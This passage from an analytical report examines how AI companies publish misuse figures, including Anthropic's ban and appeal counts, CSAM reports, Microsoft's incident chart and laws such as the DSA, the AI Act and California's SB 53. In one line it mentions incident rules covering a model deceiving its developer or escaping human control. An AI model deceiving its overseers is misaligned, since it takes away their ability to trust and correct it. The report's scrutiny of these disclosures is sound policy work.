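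The claim that reporting discourages people from seeking help is plausible but harder to test. The best evidence for it is *Doing Their Duty* (2014), in which the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states. He found that laws requiring therapists to warn about violent patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. This may be because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided patients who had them, but the states may also have differed in ways he could not measure. The result applies to chatbots only if talking to one makes people less violent. Nobody has shown that it does, and the 500 recommendations to seek help did not prevent the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

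OpenAI tries to limit the deterrent by treating suicidal users differently. It directs them to professional help instead of reporting them to the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But many people who think about killing others also think about killing themselves, as Van Rootselaar evidently did, and these users can't know in advance which rule a reviewer will apply.

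On this evidence, "imminent" seems harder to defend than "credible". Dropping "credible" would flood the police with reports about novelists and angry teenagers. "Imminent" excludes people who are dangerous but have not planned a date, and Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after her ban. But the police can do little about a person who may become violent next year, so a company that drops "imminent" also needs someone else to tell. OpenAI writes that it may contact "others who are best positioned to help" in some sensitive cases, which for a troubled 17-year-old could mean a parent or a crisis team.

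## What the published numbers measure

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the requests it received from governments. From January to June 2026, governments asked for the content of accounts 146 times and for other account data 620 times, and made 28 emergency requests. These figures measure how interested the authorities were in OpenAI's users, which depends on much more than how dangerous the users are. The page doesn't give the number of users OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative.

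Most published figures on misuse have a similar gap between what the company counted and what the reader wants to know. To judge a figure, you need to know what the company counted, over what period and out of what total, and what else could have changed the number.

### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic has now published figures for four half-years. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

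| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

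Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, doubled in the following half-year and then rose almost eightfold. The company published the latest figures on 23 July 2026 without explaining the rise. Several things besides the number of people misusing Claude affect the total, so the rise does not necessarily mean that eight times as many people were misusing it.

The range of rules behind the ban totals may have changed. In its report on early 2025, Anthropic described bans only as a response to violations of its usage policy. In the next report, it added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier totals left out bans for those violations. The wording changed one report before the jump in bans, so it can't explain the jump alone, but stricter enforcement of the added rules could.

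The total also counts accounts, and one operation can use thousands of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That is an average of 8,000 accounts per company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes DeepSeek's accounts as sharing payment methods and sending synchronized traffic. But 24,000 accounts would be 0.2% of the bans in early 2026, so these three campaigns explain very little of the rise.

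Some banned accounts may never have been used. *Claude Is Banning Paid Accounts Within Seconds of Signup* describes unconfirmed complaints from people who say that Anthropic charged and banned them within the same minute, before they had typed a message. If Anthropic does screen new accounts this way, one person with a program that creates accounts could add thousands of bans to the count without sending Claude a message.

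Claude also gained many users. *Anthropic Reports One Million New Sign-Ups Per Day* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, puts sign-ups at one million a day in March 2026. Bans averaged about 63,000 a day in that half-year, or roughly six for every hundred new accounts if sign-ups continued at the March rate. It isn't clear that they did, and without a comparable figure for 2025, outsiders can't tell whether bans rose relative to sign-ups.

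Revenue is another rough check. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, going by the quarterly figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). It took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the quarters before and after it, the total for the second half of 2025 was between $2.8 billion and $6.1 billion, and revenue then grew about three- to sixfold. Bans grew faster, but free accounts bring in no revenue and are probably the easiest to create in bulk.

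Several moderate changes can multiply into a large one, as in this invented example.

| | Earlier half-year | Later half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share of users who misuse the service | 1% | 1% |
| Accounts per abuser | 2 | 4 |
| Share of abusers' accounts that the company catches | 25% | 50% |
| Bans | 50,000 | 400,000 |

Bans rise eightfold here, although the number of abusers only doubles and their share of all users stays the same. Two of the changes may also be connected, because abusers who are caught sooner open replacement accounts sooner, and each replacement is another account to ban.

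Misuse may still have increased a great deal, but the number of bans doesn't measure by how much.

### What appeals show about mistakes

新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, treats the same figures as evidence of mass wrongful banning. It says Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent people than let one guilty person go. It also assumes most people who appeal are heavy users who depend on Claude for their work.

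A failed appeal doesn't show whether the ban was right. A scammer loses nothing by appealing, and the team that enforces the rules also reviews the appeals, so it may repeat its own mistake.

The success rate of appeals is also a poor estimate of how many bans were mistaken, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal in early 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of its bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account. It could be higher if reviewers rejected many valid appeals.

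The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, too large a change to be due to rounding. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. It may also have reviewed appeals more carefully, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as a wrong guess about where they live. Getting better at correcting mistakes raises the rate, which makes a company look worse, and rejecting every appeal lowers it to zero.

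Timing also affects the figures slightly. Someone banned in late June may appeal in July, so the appeals counted in one half-year aren't all against bans in the same row of the table.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. For early 2026 it gave 15,079 "reports". One report can contain several files, so dividing 15,079 by 5,005 doesn't give a growth rate.

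The detection method also changed. Anthropic mentioned only hash matching in its first report and in its report on early 2025. In its report on late 2025, when the count rose eightfold, it also mentioned classifiers. Some of that rise may therefore be material that Anthropic couldn't detect before.

Classifiers can't account for all of the later growth. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of its early 2026 reports to hash matching and only 2,018 to the classifier for new material. Another 193 concern grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the published total. The gap is under 2% and may have an innocent explanation, such as follow-up reports that fit none of the categories, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

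About five in six of the reports came from hash matching, so the total mostly measures how often people upload known material to Claude. It is a poor measure of how often people use AI to create new material, though many readers will take it as one.

OpenAI's total for early 2026 is more than eight times as high as Anthropic's. The companies don't count the same things, however.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
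|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 15,079 reports, January to June 2026 | 126,597 reports, January to June 2026 | Counts of reports, with no separate share for AI |
| What leads to a report | Mainly uploads, plus some cases of grooming and similar abuse | Uploads and requests | Not limited to AI products |
| Repeat reports | Not explained | Included | Not comparable without the AI share |

OpenAI reports people who ask for abusive material as well as people who upload it, so an image generator gives it another kind of case to report. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or file, and that it counts the supplementary reports it sends when it learns more about a serious case, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders.

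OpenAI's 126,597 reports contained 126,226 pieces of content, so at least 371 reports contained none. The number could be higher because some reports can contain several pieces. Some of the reports without content may be supplements or reports about written requests.

OpenAI's total was 69% higher than the 75,027 reports of early 2025. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that the early 2025 figure couldn't include reports involving the video app Sora, which OpenAI released that September. The two periods therefore differ in the products covered as well as the number of users.

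The same article notes that Google publishes its NCMEC counts without saying what percentage involves AI. Google also runs email, file storage and video services, where people can share illegal images without using AI. Ranking it against OpenAI or Anthropic by these counts would mostly reflect the sizes and types of their businesses.

NCMEC found that reports involving generative AI rose by 1,325% between 2023 and 2024. This is stronger evidence of a widespread change than any one company's count because it draws on reports from many companies. But the total also rises when companies start searching for such material or improve their tools.

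### Microsoft's incident figures

Microsoft publishes a chart of AI cases in 2025, sorted by impact. According to the text above the chart, more than 600 of the year's roughly 11,000 submissions "escalated to full AI safety or security cases, as depicted in the chart below". On that reading, the chart's percentages are shares of those 600 or more cases.

There are reasons to doubt that the chart covers the 600 cases Microsoft escalated. It would be strange for 28% of escalated cases to be "not a vulnerability". The smallest category is also only 0.1%, but a single case out of 600 would be 0.17%. With ordinary rounding, a category that small requires at least 667 cases. Microsoft's two notes on the chart don't give the number of cases.

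The next table shows how much depends on this. It applies the published percentages first to 600 cases and then to 11,000.

| Impact | Share | Out of 600 | Out of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% | 168 | 3,080 |
| Information disclosure | 21.3% | 128 | 2,343 |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% | 78 | 1,430 |
| Spoofing, or posing as someone else | 7.8% | 47 | 858 |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% | 44 | 814 |
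| Eight other categories | 22.5% | 135 | 2,475 |

The same Microsoft page could be used to support two totals for the cases of harm from AI output that the company recorded in 2025, 78 or 1,430. Microsoft calls the data "inherently noisy" and advises readers to treat the results as "directional". That is a fair warning against reading the percentages too precisely, but it leaves unclear which total to use.

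The 11,000 figure is also ambiguous, because the Security Response Center handles flaws in all kinds of Microsoft software and the company doesn't say that every submission concerned AI. If they all did, about one AI report in 18 was serious enough to become a full case. Otherwise, that fraction may mostly reflect how many of the reports were about AI.

Microsoft lists malicious use among the most frequent subjects of the submissions but gives no number for it. "AI-derived harm" can't serve as a substitute, because it describes a case's impact, and a malfunction can also produce harmful output.

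More importantly for studying misuse, a reported flaw shows that something could go wrong, which is different from observed abuse. The person who submits it is often a researcher who tried the attack in order to report it. If Microsoft doubled its rewards for such reports, submissions would probably rise even if no criminal changed their behaviour.

Abuse can also occur without any flaw, as when a scammer has Copilot translate a love letter. If the victim reported this to the Security Response Center, staff might reasonably classify it as "not a vulnerability", so reports in that category may still describe real harm.

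The number of reports also doesn't indicate how much damage a flaw could do. The fault in Copilot's audit log may have affected many customers, while 30 researchers might each report the same harmless trick. Measuring how often people abuse Microsoft's products would require figures from its monitoring of actual use, like Anthropic's ban figures but with the reasons for the bans included.

### Rates that would tell readers more

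Anthropic has disclosed one figure with a denominator, in a document for investors. According to EconoTimes, customers the company had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

This figure is useful because it can be compared with later periods even if the company grows. But it measures money, so one large reseller can outweigh thousands of small scammers, and it leaves out anyone on a free account. It also includes everything those customers paid, even for legitimate work. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement may reduce its revenue, which suggests it hadn't cut off all of these customers.

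The most informative measure of misuse itself would be an estimate of abusive conversations per million. A company can't get this estimate from a count of flags, so it has to draw a random sample of conversations and have someone judge each one.

The hypothetical provider in the discussion of false alarms had 100 million conversations, of which 10,000 were abusive. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one abusive one, too few for an estimate. A separate random sample of 10,000 from the roughly one million conversations the classifier flagged would contain about 94 abusive ones. The provider could then estimate that between 7,600 and 11,400 of all the flagged conversations were abusive.

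The abuse the classifier missed is harder to measure. In the example, it missed 500 conversations among 99 million. A sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain none of them, and by the rule of three, finding none would let the provider rule out only totals above about 30,000. To lower that limit to 1,000, the provider would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no abuse. At five minutes each, that would take human reviewers 25,000 hours.

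A slower and more thorough AI model could do most of this reading, with people checking part of its work. In a Microsoft study, software classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations without any researcher reading them, which suggests that the scale is manageable. For misuse, however, people would have to read at least a few conversations, because a model can't flag what it fails to recognize.

Even a good estimate would miss tasks split across several accounts and might leave out customers with zero data retention. The company should publish these exclusions next to the rate.

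The second useful number is the error rate in a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. Suppose Anthropic had staff who weren't involved in the original decisions recheck 2,000 of its 11.4 million bans, and they found 60 mistakes. The error rate would be about 3%, plus or minus roughly 0.75 percentage points. That would mean between 260,000 and 430,000 wrongful bans, a far narrower range than the 42,000 to 1.2 million estimated from appeals. At ten minutes per account, the recheck would take about 330 hours, which seems too little work to be a reason not to do it.

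Anthropic could also use those 2,000 accounts to report why it bans people. It could give the share that had committed fraud or tried to hack someone, the share that had only used Claude from an unsupported country, and the share that had never sent a message. Dividing the size of each group by the number of active accounts would then show whether, say, fraud was growing faster than the service.

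In their child safety figures, companies could count distinct users and files as well as reports. They could also separate uploads, requests, and images that their own models produced. The last group would probably be the smallest, but the AI company is most directly responsible for it.

A company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it, so its published rate may make it seem more dangerous than a careless competitor. Abuse rates are therefore better for following one company over time than for ranking several. When a company changes its detection method, it should run the old and new methods on the same conversations for at least one period. If the old method finds 80 abusive conversations per million and the new one finds 120, readers will know that the 50% increase came from the method.

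## What laws and shared frameworks ask companies to report

The numbers on Anthropic's Transparency Hub have different legal status. Anthropic voluntarily publishes the number of accounts it bans. US law requires it to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but doesn't require it to publish the number of reports. European law requires it to publish a report on content moderation.

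Threat intelligence reports are voluntary too. A company can stop publishing them, or leave out an embarrassing case, without breaking any of the rules below. The table shows those rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who it binds | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report to NCMEC | Online services | Knowledge of apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or enticement | As soon as reasonably possible | Nothing, unless the company publishes a count |
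| EU Digital Services Act, transparency report | Online intermediaries | The calendar | Yearly, or twice a year for very large services | The whole report |
| EU Digital Services Act, threats to life | Services that store users' material | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Nothing about the case |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
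| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A yearly report by the state |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Volunteers | The company's own decision | None | The company's answers |

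### Child sexual abuse material in the US

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent offence once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The law doesn't require providers to monitor users or scan their files, so a company that does neither has little to report.

Providers also decide what goes into a report. They can leave out the user's email address, the internet address and the files themselves, so a report can satisfy the law and still contain too little for the police to identify anyone. Providers can also choose whether to report an offence that somebody only seems to be planning, so OpenAI may be doing more than the law requires when it reports a purely written request for abusive images.

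Congress tightened the law in May 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It added child trafficking and enticement to the offenses providers must report, and it required providers to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The maximum fine for a first deliberate failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

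### Which parts of a chatbot fall under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that transmit, store or find material supplied by other people. Chatbots don't fit this description well because most of what their users read comes from the company's own model. Regulators and companies have therefore had to consider chatbots' features separately.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies most clearly to chatbots that search the web. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer by searching the web. A public catalogue of custom chatbots is more like an online platform, which stores users'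 material and spreads it to the public. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, describes removing custom chatbots from its GPT Store, disabling links to shared conversations and deleting forum posts.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a private conversation in which the chatbot doesn't search. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and needs to do so to work. They add that a model answering from memory does the same job as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question open, noting that the European Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report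 Cover Letter* lists the ordinary chat interface among the services it covers.

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the danger isn't imminent. If private chats count as hosting, a case like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's would involve a legal duty to report if it happened in Europe. OpenAI had treated referral in that case as a matter for its own policy.

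### Anthropic's first DSA report

Anthropic's first report under the DSA covers 1 May to 31 December 2025. Anthropic says the law covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, and its overview doesn't list them. Web search is evidently one, because the overview describes how Anthropic and its search provider block web addresses that contain illegal material. Anthropic also reports on its own detection systems, user complaints and action against accounts.

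The overview devotes more space to safeguards such as Claude's training, though it says these also protect parts of the service that the law doesn't cover. It also says the official template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

Readers can't combine Anthropic's DSA report with the ban totals on the same website, because its eight months span parts of two of Anthropic's half-year periods and it leaves out features that the worldwide totals include. For instance, a scammer who used Claude only to translate love letters would be in the ban total if Anthropic caught them, but might not be in the DSA figures.

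Figures reported on a standard form can be misleading, as OpenAI's filing shows. The company enters user warnings under "suspension" of the service, so its count of suspensions includes people who never lost access. If it removes a post and closes the author's account, it counts two actions for one piece of content. It sorts complaints by what the complainant alleged, even when reviewers found a different violation or none.

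The DSA also requires companies to report the error rate of their automated moderation, which they rarely publish voluntarily. OpenAI wrote under that heading in the text of its 2024 report that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one in an internal test. That figure doesn't show how often the system was wrong.

From January 2027 OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things, and undergo independent audits. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic said its average was "well below" the DSA threshold in the six months to October 2025, but Claude has gained many users since.

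### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

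The Act says only that providers must report "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this into deadlines, counted from when a company learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
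- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must report even if they don't sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that hasn't signed must find another way to show that it complies.

Signatories also have to look for incidents in sources such as press reports and research papers, and give users and outsiders a way to report them. The duty to look is an advantage over the American rule on CSAM, because a model's developer seldom sees the harm on its own service. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

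The Act has a second incident rule, for "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring. The EU has postponed its rules for most of these systems to 2 December 2027.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, combines public and private duties. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic therefore keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, meant to satisfy SB 53 and similar laws, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which overlaps with it but remains voluntary and can go further.

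Developers report critical safety incidents privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The narrow definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like weapons of mass destruction or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition also covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. An incident without injury or damage counts only if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

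New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A short deadline means the authorities are warned sooner, although the company will often know less about what happened. A developer subject to both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The clearest targets are "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Most of the AI Act classifies systems by risk or purpose, but this ban names a kind of misuse that also appears in companies' usage policies.

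European regulators already had some power over such pictures. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool, Grok, appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But that investigation relied on the Digital Services Act, which is better suited to a platform where images spread than to an app that makes them for one user. The new ban applies to the tool, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

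Consent is the difficult part of building a filter. A classifier can recognize nudity and perhaps a real person's face, but the picture doesn't show whether that person consented. A cautious provider will probably block all sexual images of identifiable people, including some that the law permits.

A company without an image generator can still contribute to image abuse. Claude can't generate pictures of people, but Anthropic acknowledges that somebody could use it to write software for producing abusive images.

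The ban doesn't require companies to count attempts to make such images. Unless companies choose to publish those counts, outsiders will have to judge the ban's effect from fines, complaints and how easy the apps are to find.

### The Hiroshima framework

The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part.

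Because companies answer the same questions, their procedures are easier to compare than in annual reports, where each company picks its own headings. But the questions cover how a company works, not how much abuse it found, and the OECD doesn't verify the answers. A company could describe an excellent process for investigating fraud without disclosing a single case. The questionnaire now has a version 2.0, so anyone comparing two companies should check that both answered the same version.

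The OECD also has a common framework for reporting individual AI incidents. In draft guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) said it would align its incident reports with that framework where possible.

### What the incident rules miss

Most of the cases that companies describe in their threat reports would not trigger an incident report in California. Suppose a romance-scam network takes $5,000 from each of 1,000 people. The total is $5 million, and California's threshold for damage is $1 billion. Two hundred such networks would together take $1 billion, but each would count as a separate incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting probably wouldn't qualify either, because eight victims died and the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from particular kinds of conduct.

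The European definition is much broader, because a single death or serious harm to one person's rights can be enough. A fake nude used to harass a classmate might qualify. But the model must have led to the harm at least indirectly, and a company can argue that a scammer would have succeeded with another translation tool. The Kenyan propaganda posts, which had no known effect, would almost certainly not count.

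Rules that require a report only when harm occurs also don't cover failed attempts. Anthropic told governments about the missile developers in northern Yemen even though it had no evidence of a working weapon. Another company could have closed the accounts without telling anyone.

The rules on frontier models are narrow in scope because legislators wrote them to deal with disasters, and fraud and harassment were already crimes that victims could report. But victims often don't know that AI was involved, or which company's model was used.

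### Whether the duties should be wider

The best argument for a wider reporting duty is that voluntary reporting depends on companies' willingness to report. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed cases and get bad press for them, while a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer. A common duty would remove that advantage. It could also let an authority recognize one fraud network in reports from four companies that had each seen only part of it.

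The workload is a serious objection to a duty to report every case. At five minutes per report, the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take 950,000 hours. Reporting totals for each kind of harm would take far less time. A law could then require individual reports only for larger cases, such as those with more than 100 known victims, and exempt small companies.

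The privacy objection is harder to answer because a report on a scammer may contain the victims' messages, and a report on "deceptive political content" could give a government the names of its critics. Several of the surveillance and propaganda operations in Anthropic's reports worked for governments. Any duty to report individual cases should therefore be limited to clearly defined crimes, with restrictions on who may see the reports, as in the American law on CSAM.

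Companies also worry that publishing details will help attackers avoid detection. That is a good reason to delay some reports or keep them private, but not to withhold totals. Companies worry about lawsuits too. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice.

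A wider reporting duty could lead companies to find less misuse. If the duty applied only once a company had actual knowledge, as the NCMEC duty does, a company could save money and avoid fines by investigating less. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, but that would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

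## How to check a company's report

Because the law requires companies to publish so little about misuse, readers depend mostly on what the companies choose to tell them. Six questions help in judging a report:

1. Does the company define its categories? A reader should be able to tell whether a forged passport counts as fraud, as impersonation or not at all.
2. Does it give rates as well as totals? A thousand scammers among a million users is a much bigger problem than a thousand among a billion.
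3. Does it disclose its failures? These include abuse that the safeguards missed and innocent users whom they blocked.
4. Can outsiders check the cases? The name of a piece of malware or a screenshot of a public post gives other investigators something to look for.
5. Can readers compare one period with another? They can if the company counted the same things in the same way both times.
6. Has anyone outside the company verified the report? It matters what they verified, since testing a model doesn't confirm how many accounts the company banned.

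Cases that outsiders can check are useful to other companies as well as to sceptics. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection.

### The companies compared

The table applies the questions to the latest reports from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's column covers its early 2025 reports on enforcement and covert networks, which are mainly about Facebook and Instagram. The column for xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, covers its August 2025 risk framework and the public statements about Grok's images in January 2026.

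| Question | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined categories? | Partly. The Bug Bar defines malicious use, but the incident chart sorts cases by impact. | Mostly. A separate policy lists prohibited uses. | Mostly. The threat report has seven harm areas, but the ban total combines them all. | Mostly. The usage policy lists forbidden uses, and influence operations get a grade. | Yes. Each figure refers to a published rule for its social networks. | Partly. The framework separates malicious use from loss of control. |
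| Rates? | No. It gives 11,000 submissions but no number of users. | No. It counts test exercises and no abuse. | No. The ban total has no number of active accounts beside it. | No. The June report doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI banned. | Yes. Bullying made up 0.07% to 0.08% of content views on Facebook. | Only for tests. The target is to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. |
| Failures? | Yes. It describes the gap in Copilot's audit log. | No. It describes no abuse that got past the safeguards. | Yes. It describes harmful work that its filters allowed. | Yes. It shows propaganda that ChatGPT produced. | Yes. It counts posts that Meta removed and later restored. | Barely. The statements announce new limits but give no count of the abuse. |
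| Checkable cases? | Hardly. The main fraud case takes up one sentence. | No. Google publishes its misuse cases separately. | Often. It names malware such as DarkSword. | Partly. It prints posts from X, but X has suspended some of the accounts. | Often. The threat report lists web domains that the networks used. | No. The documents contain no case studies. |
| Comparable periods? | Barely. Only red-team testing comes with a comparison. | Hardly. The outline changed, and the exercise count covers only 2025. | Partly. Bans cover four half-years, but the method changed. | Partly. Some totals are half-yearly, but OpenAI selects its cases. | Mostly. The figures are quarterly, but Meta loosened some rules in January 2025. | No. The documents contain no series of figures. |
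| Outside verification? | Of models. Outside firms and government institutes tested some of them. | Of models. Three named firms assessed Gemini 3. | Of one method. Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. | Of some accounts. X suspended them independently. | Once. The accounting firm EY assessed the figures for late 2021. | Not of these documents, though outsiders counted Grok's images. |

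Meta does best in the table, but its figures measure abuse in social network posts, not misuse of Meta's own AI. Meta samples views of content, has reviewers label the sample and estimates what share of all views were of content that broke a rule. Its reports show that a large company can publish a rate of abuse every quarter.

Google does worst of the four companies with current documents, partly because the table uses its annual report. Google's threat intelligence group also publishes misuse cases, so someone reading only the annual report would underestimate how much Google discloses. Readers also need to consider Anthropic's table of bans together with its case studies.

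Even when a report gets a favourable answer in the table, some of its statements are less informative than others. For example, Anthropic writes that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is less reassuring about the company's strongest products than it sounds, because the report describes only a selection of cases, and Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, was public for less than three of the nine months covered.

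### Microsoft's statement that misuse "is scaling"

Microsoft lists "AI misuse is scaling" among the five trends that shaped its work over the year. It says generative AI has made convincing messages, voices and images easier to produce, and that criminals have used it to expand fraud, impersonation and deepfakes. It doesn't give the number of frauds, victims or abusive requests for any two periods, so readers can't check the claimed growth.

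The numbers in that part of the report mostly describe Microsoft's response. They include more than 100 red-team operations, response plans for 13 kinds of incident and over 11,000 submissions to the Security Response Center. Microsoft gives a comparison with the previous year only for red-team testing, which it increased.

A later chapter describes "notable growth" in reports of prompt injection against new targets, especially coding assistants, and a rise in attacks hidden in audio, images and QR codes. Microsoft attributes these trends to more capable models and "researcher experimentation", so some of the growth comes from people testing the products. Prompt injection is also a different problem from misuse by a user.

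The statement is probably still true. NCMEC received far more reports involving generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and the tone of Google's threat reports became more alarmed during 2026. But anyone who cites Microsoft's report for the trend is relying on the company's judgement rather than a measurement.

Microsoft could measure at least some AI misuse. It already receives complaints from people contacted by scammers posing as Microsoft. If it asked them the same questions every year, it could publish the share who had heard a cloned voice or dealt with a chatbot. That would show whether AI was becoming more common in this type of fraud.

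### When the company is the target

A company's interests matter most when it reports on attacks against itself or its industry. In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, that were used to criticize American technology policy under false identities.

OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as ordinary Americans, they had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted these alongside links to real news stories. The operators also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying.

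The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people or accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor public opinion online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing the data but no ideas for collecting it.

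OpenAI linked the second group to X accounts that claimed hackers or others had obtained their ChatGPT data. It calls these claims "entirely false" but doesn't explain how it checked them. The link to the group is also indirect. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on their behaviour. They reposted material from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. That is reasonable evidence of coordination, but it doesn't identify who was in charge.

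#### The Category One grade

OpenAI gave the activity the lowest grade on the Breakout Scale, Category One, because it stayed on one platform and did not spread to a new audience. Most of the posts attracted little or no visible reaction.

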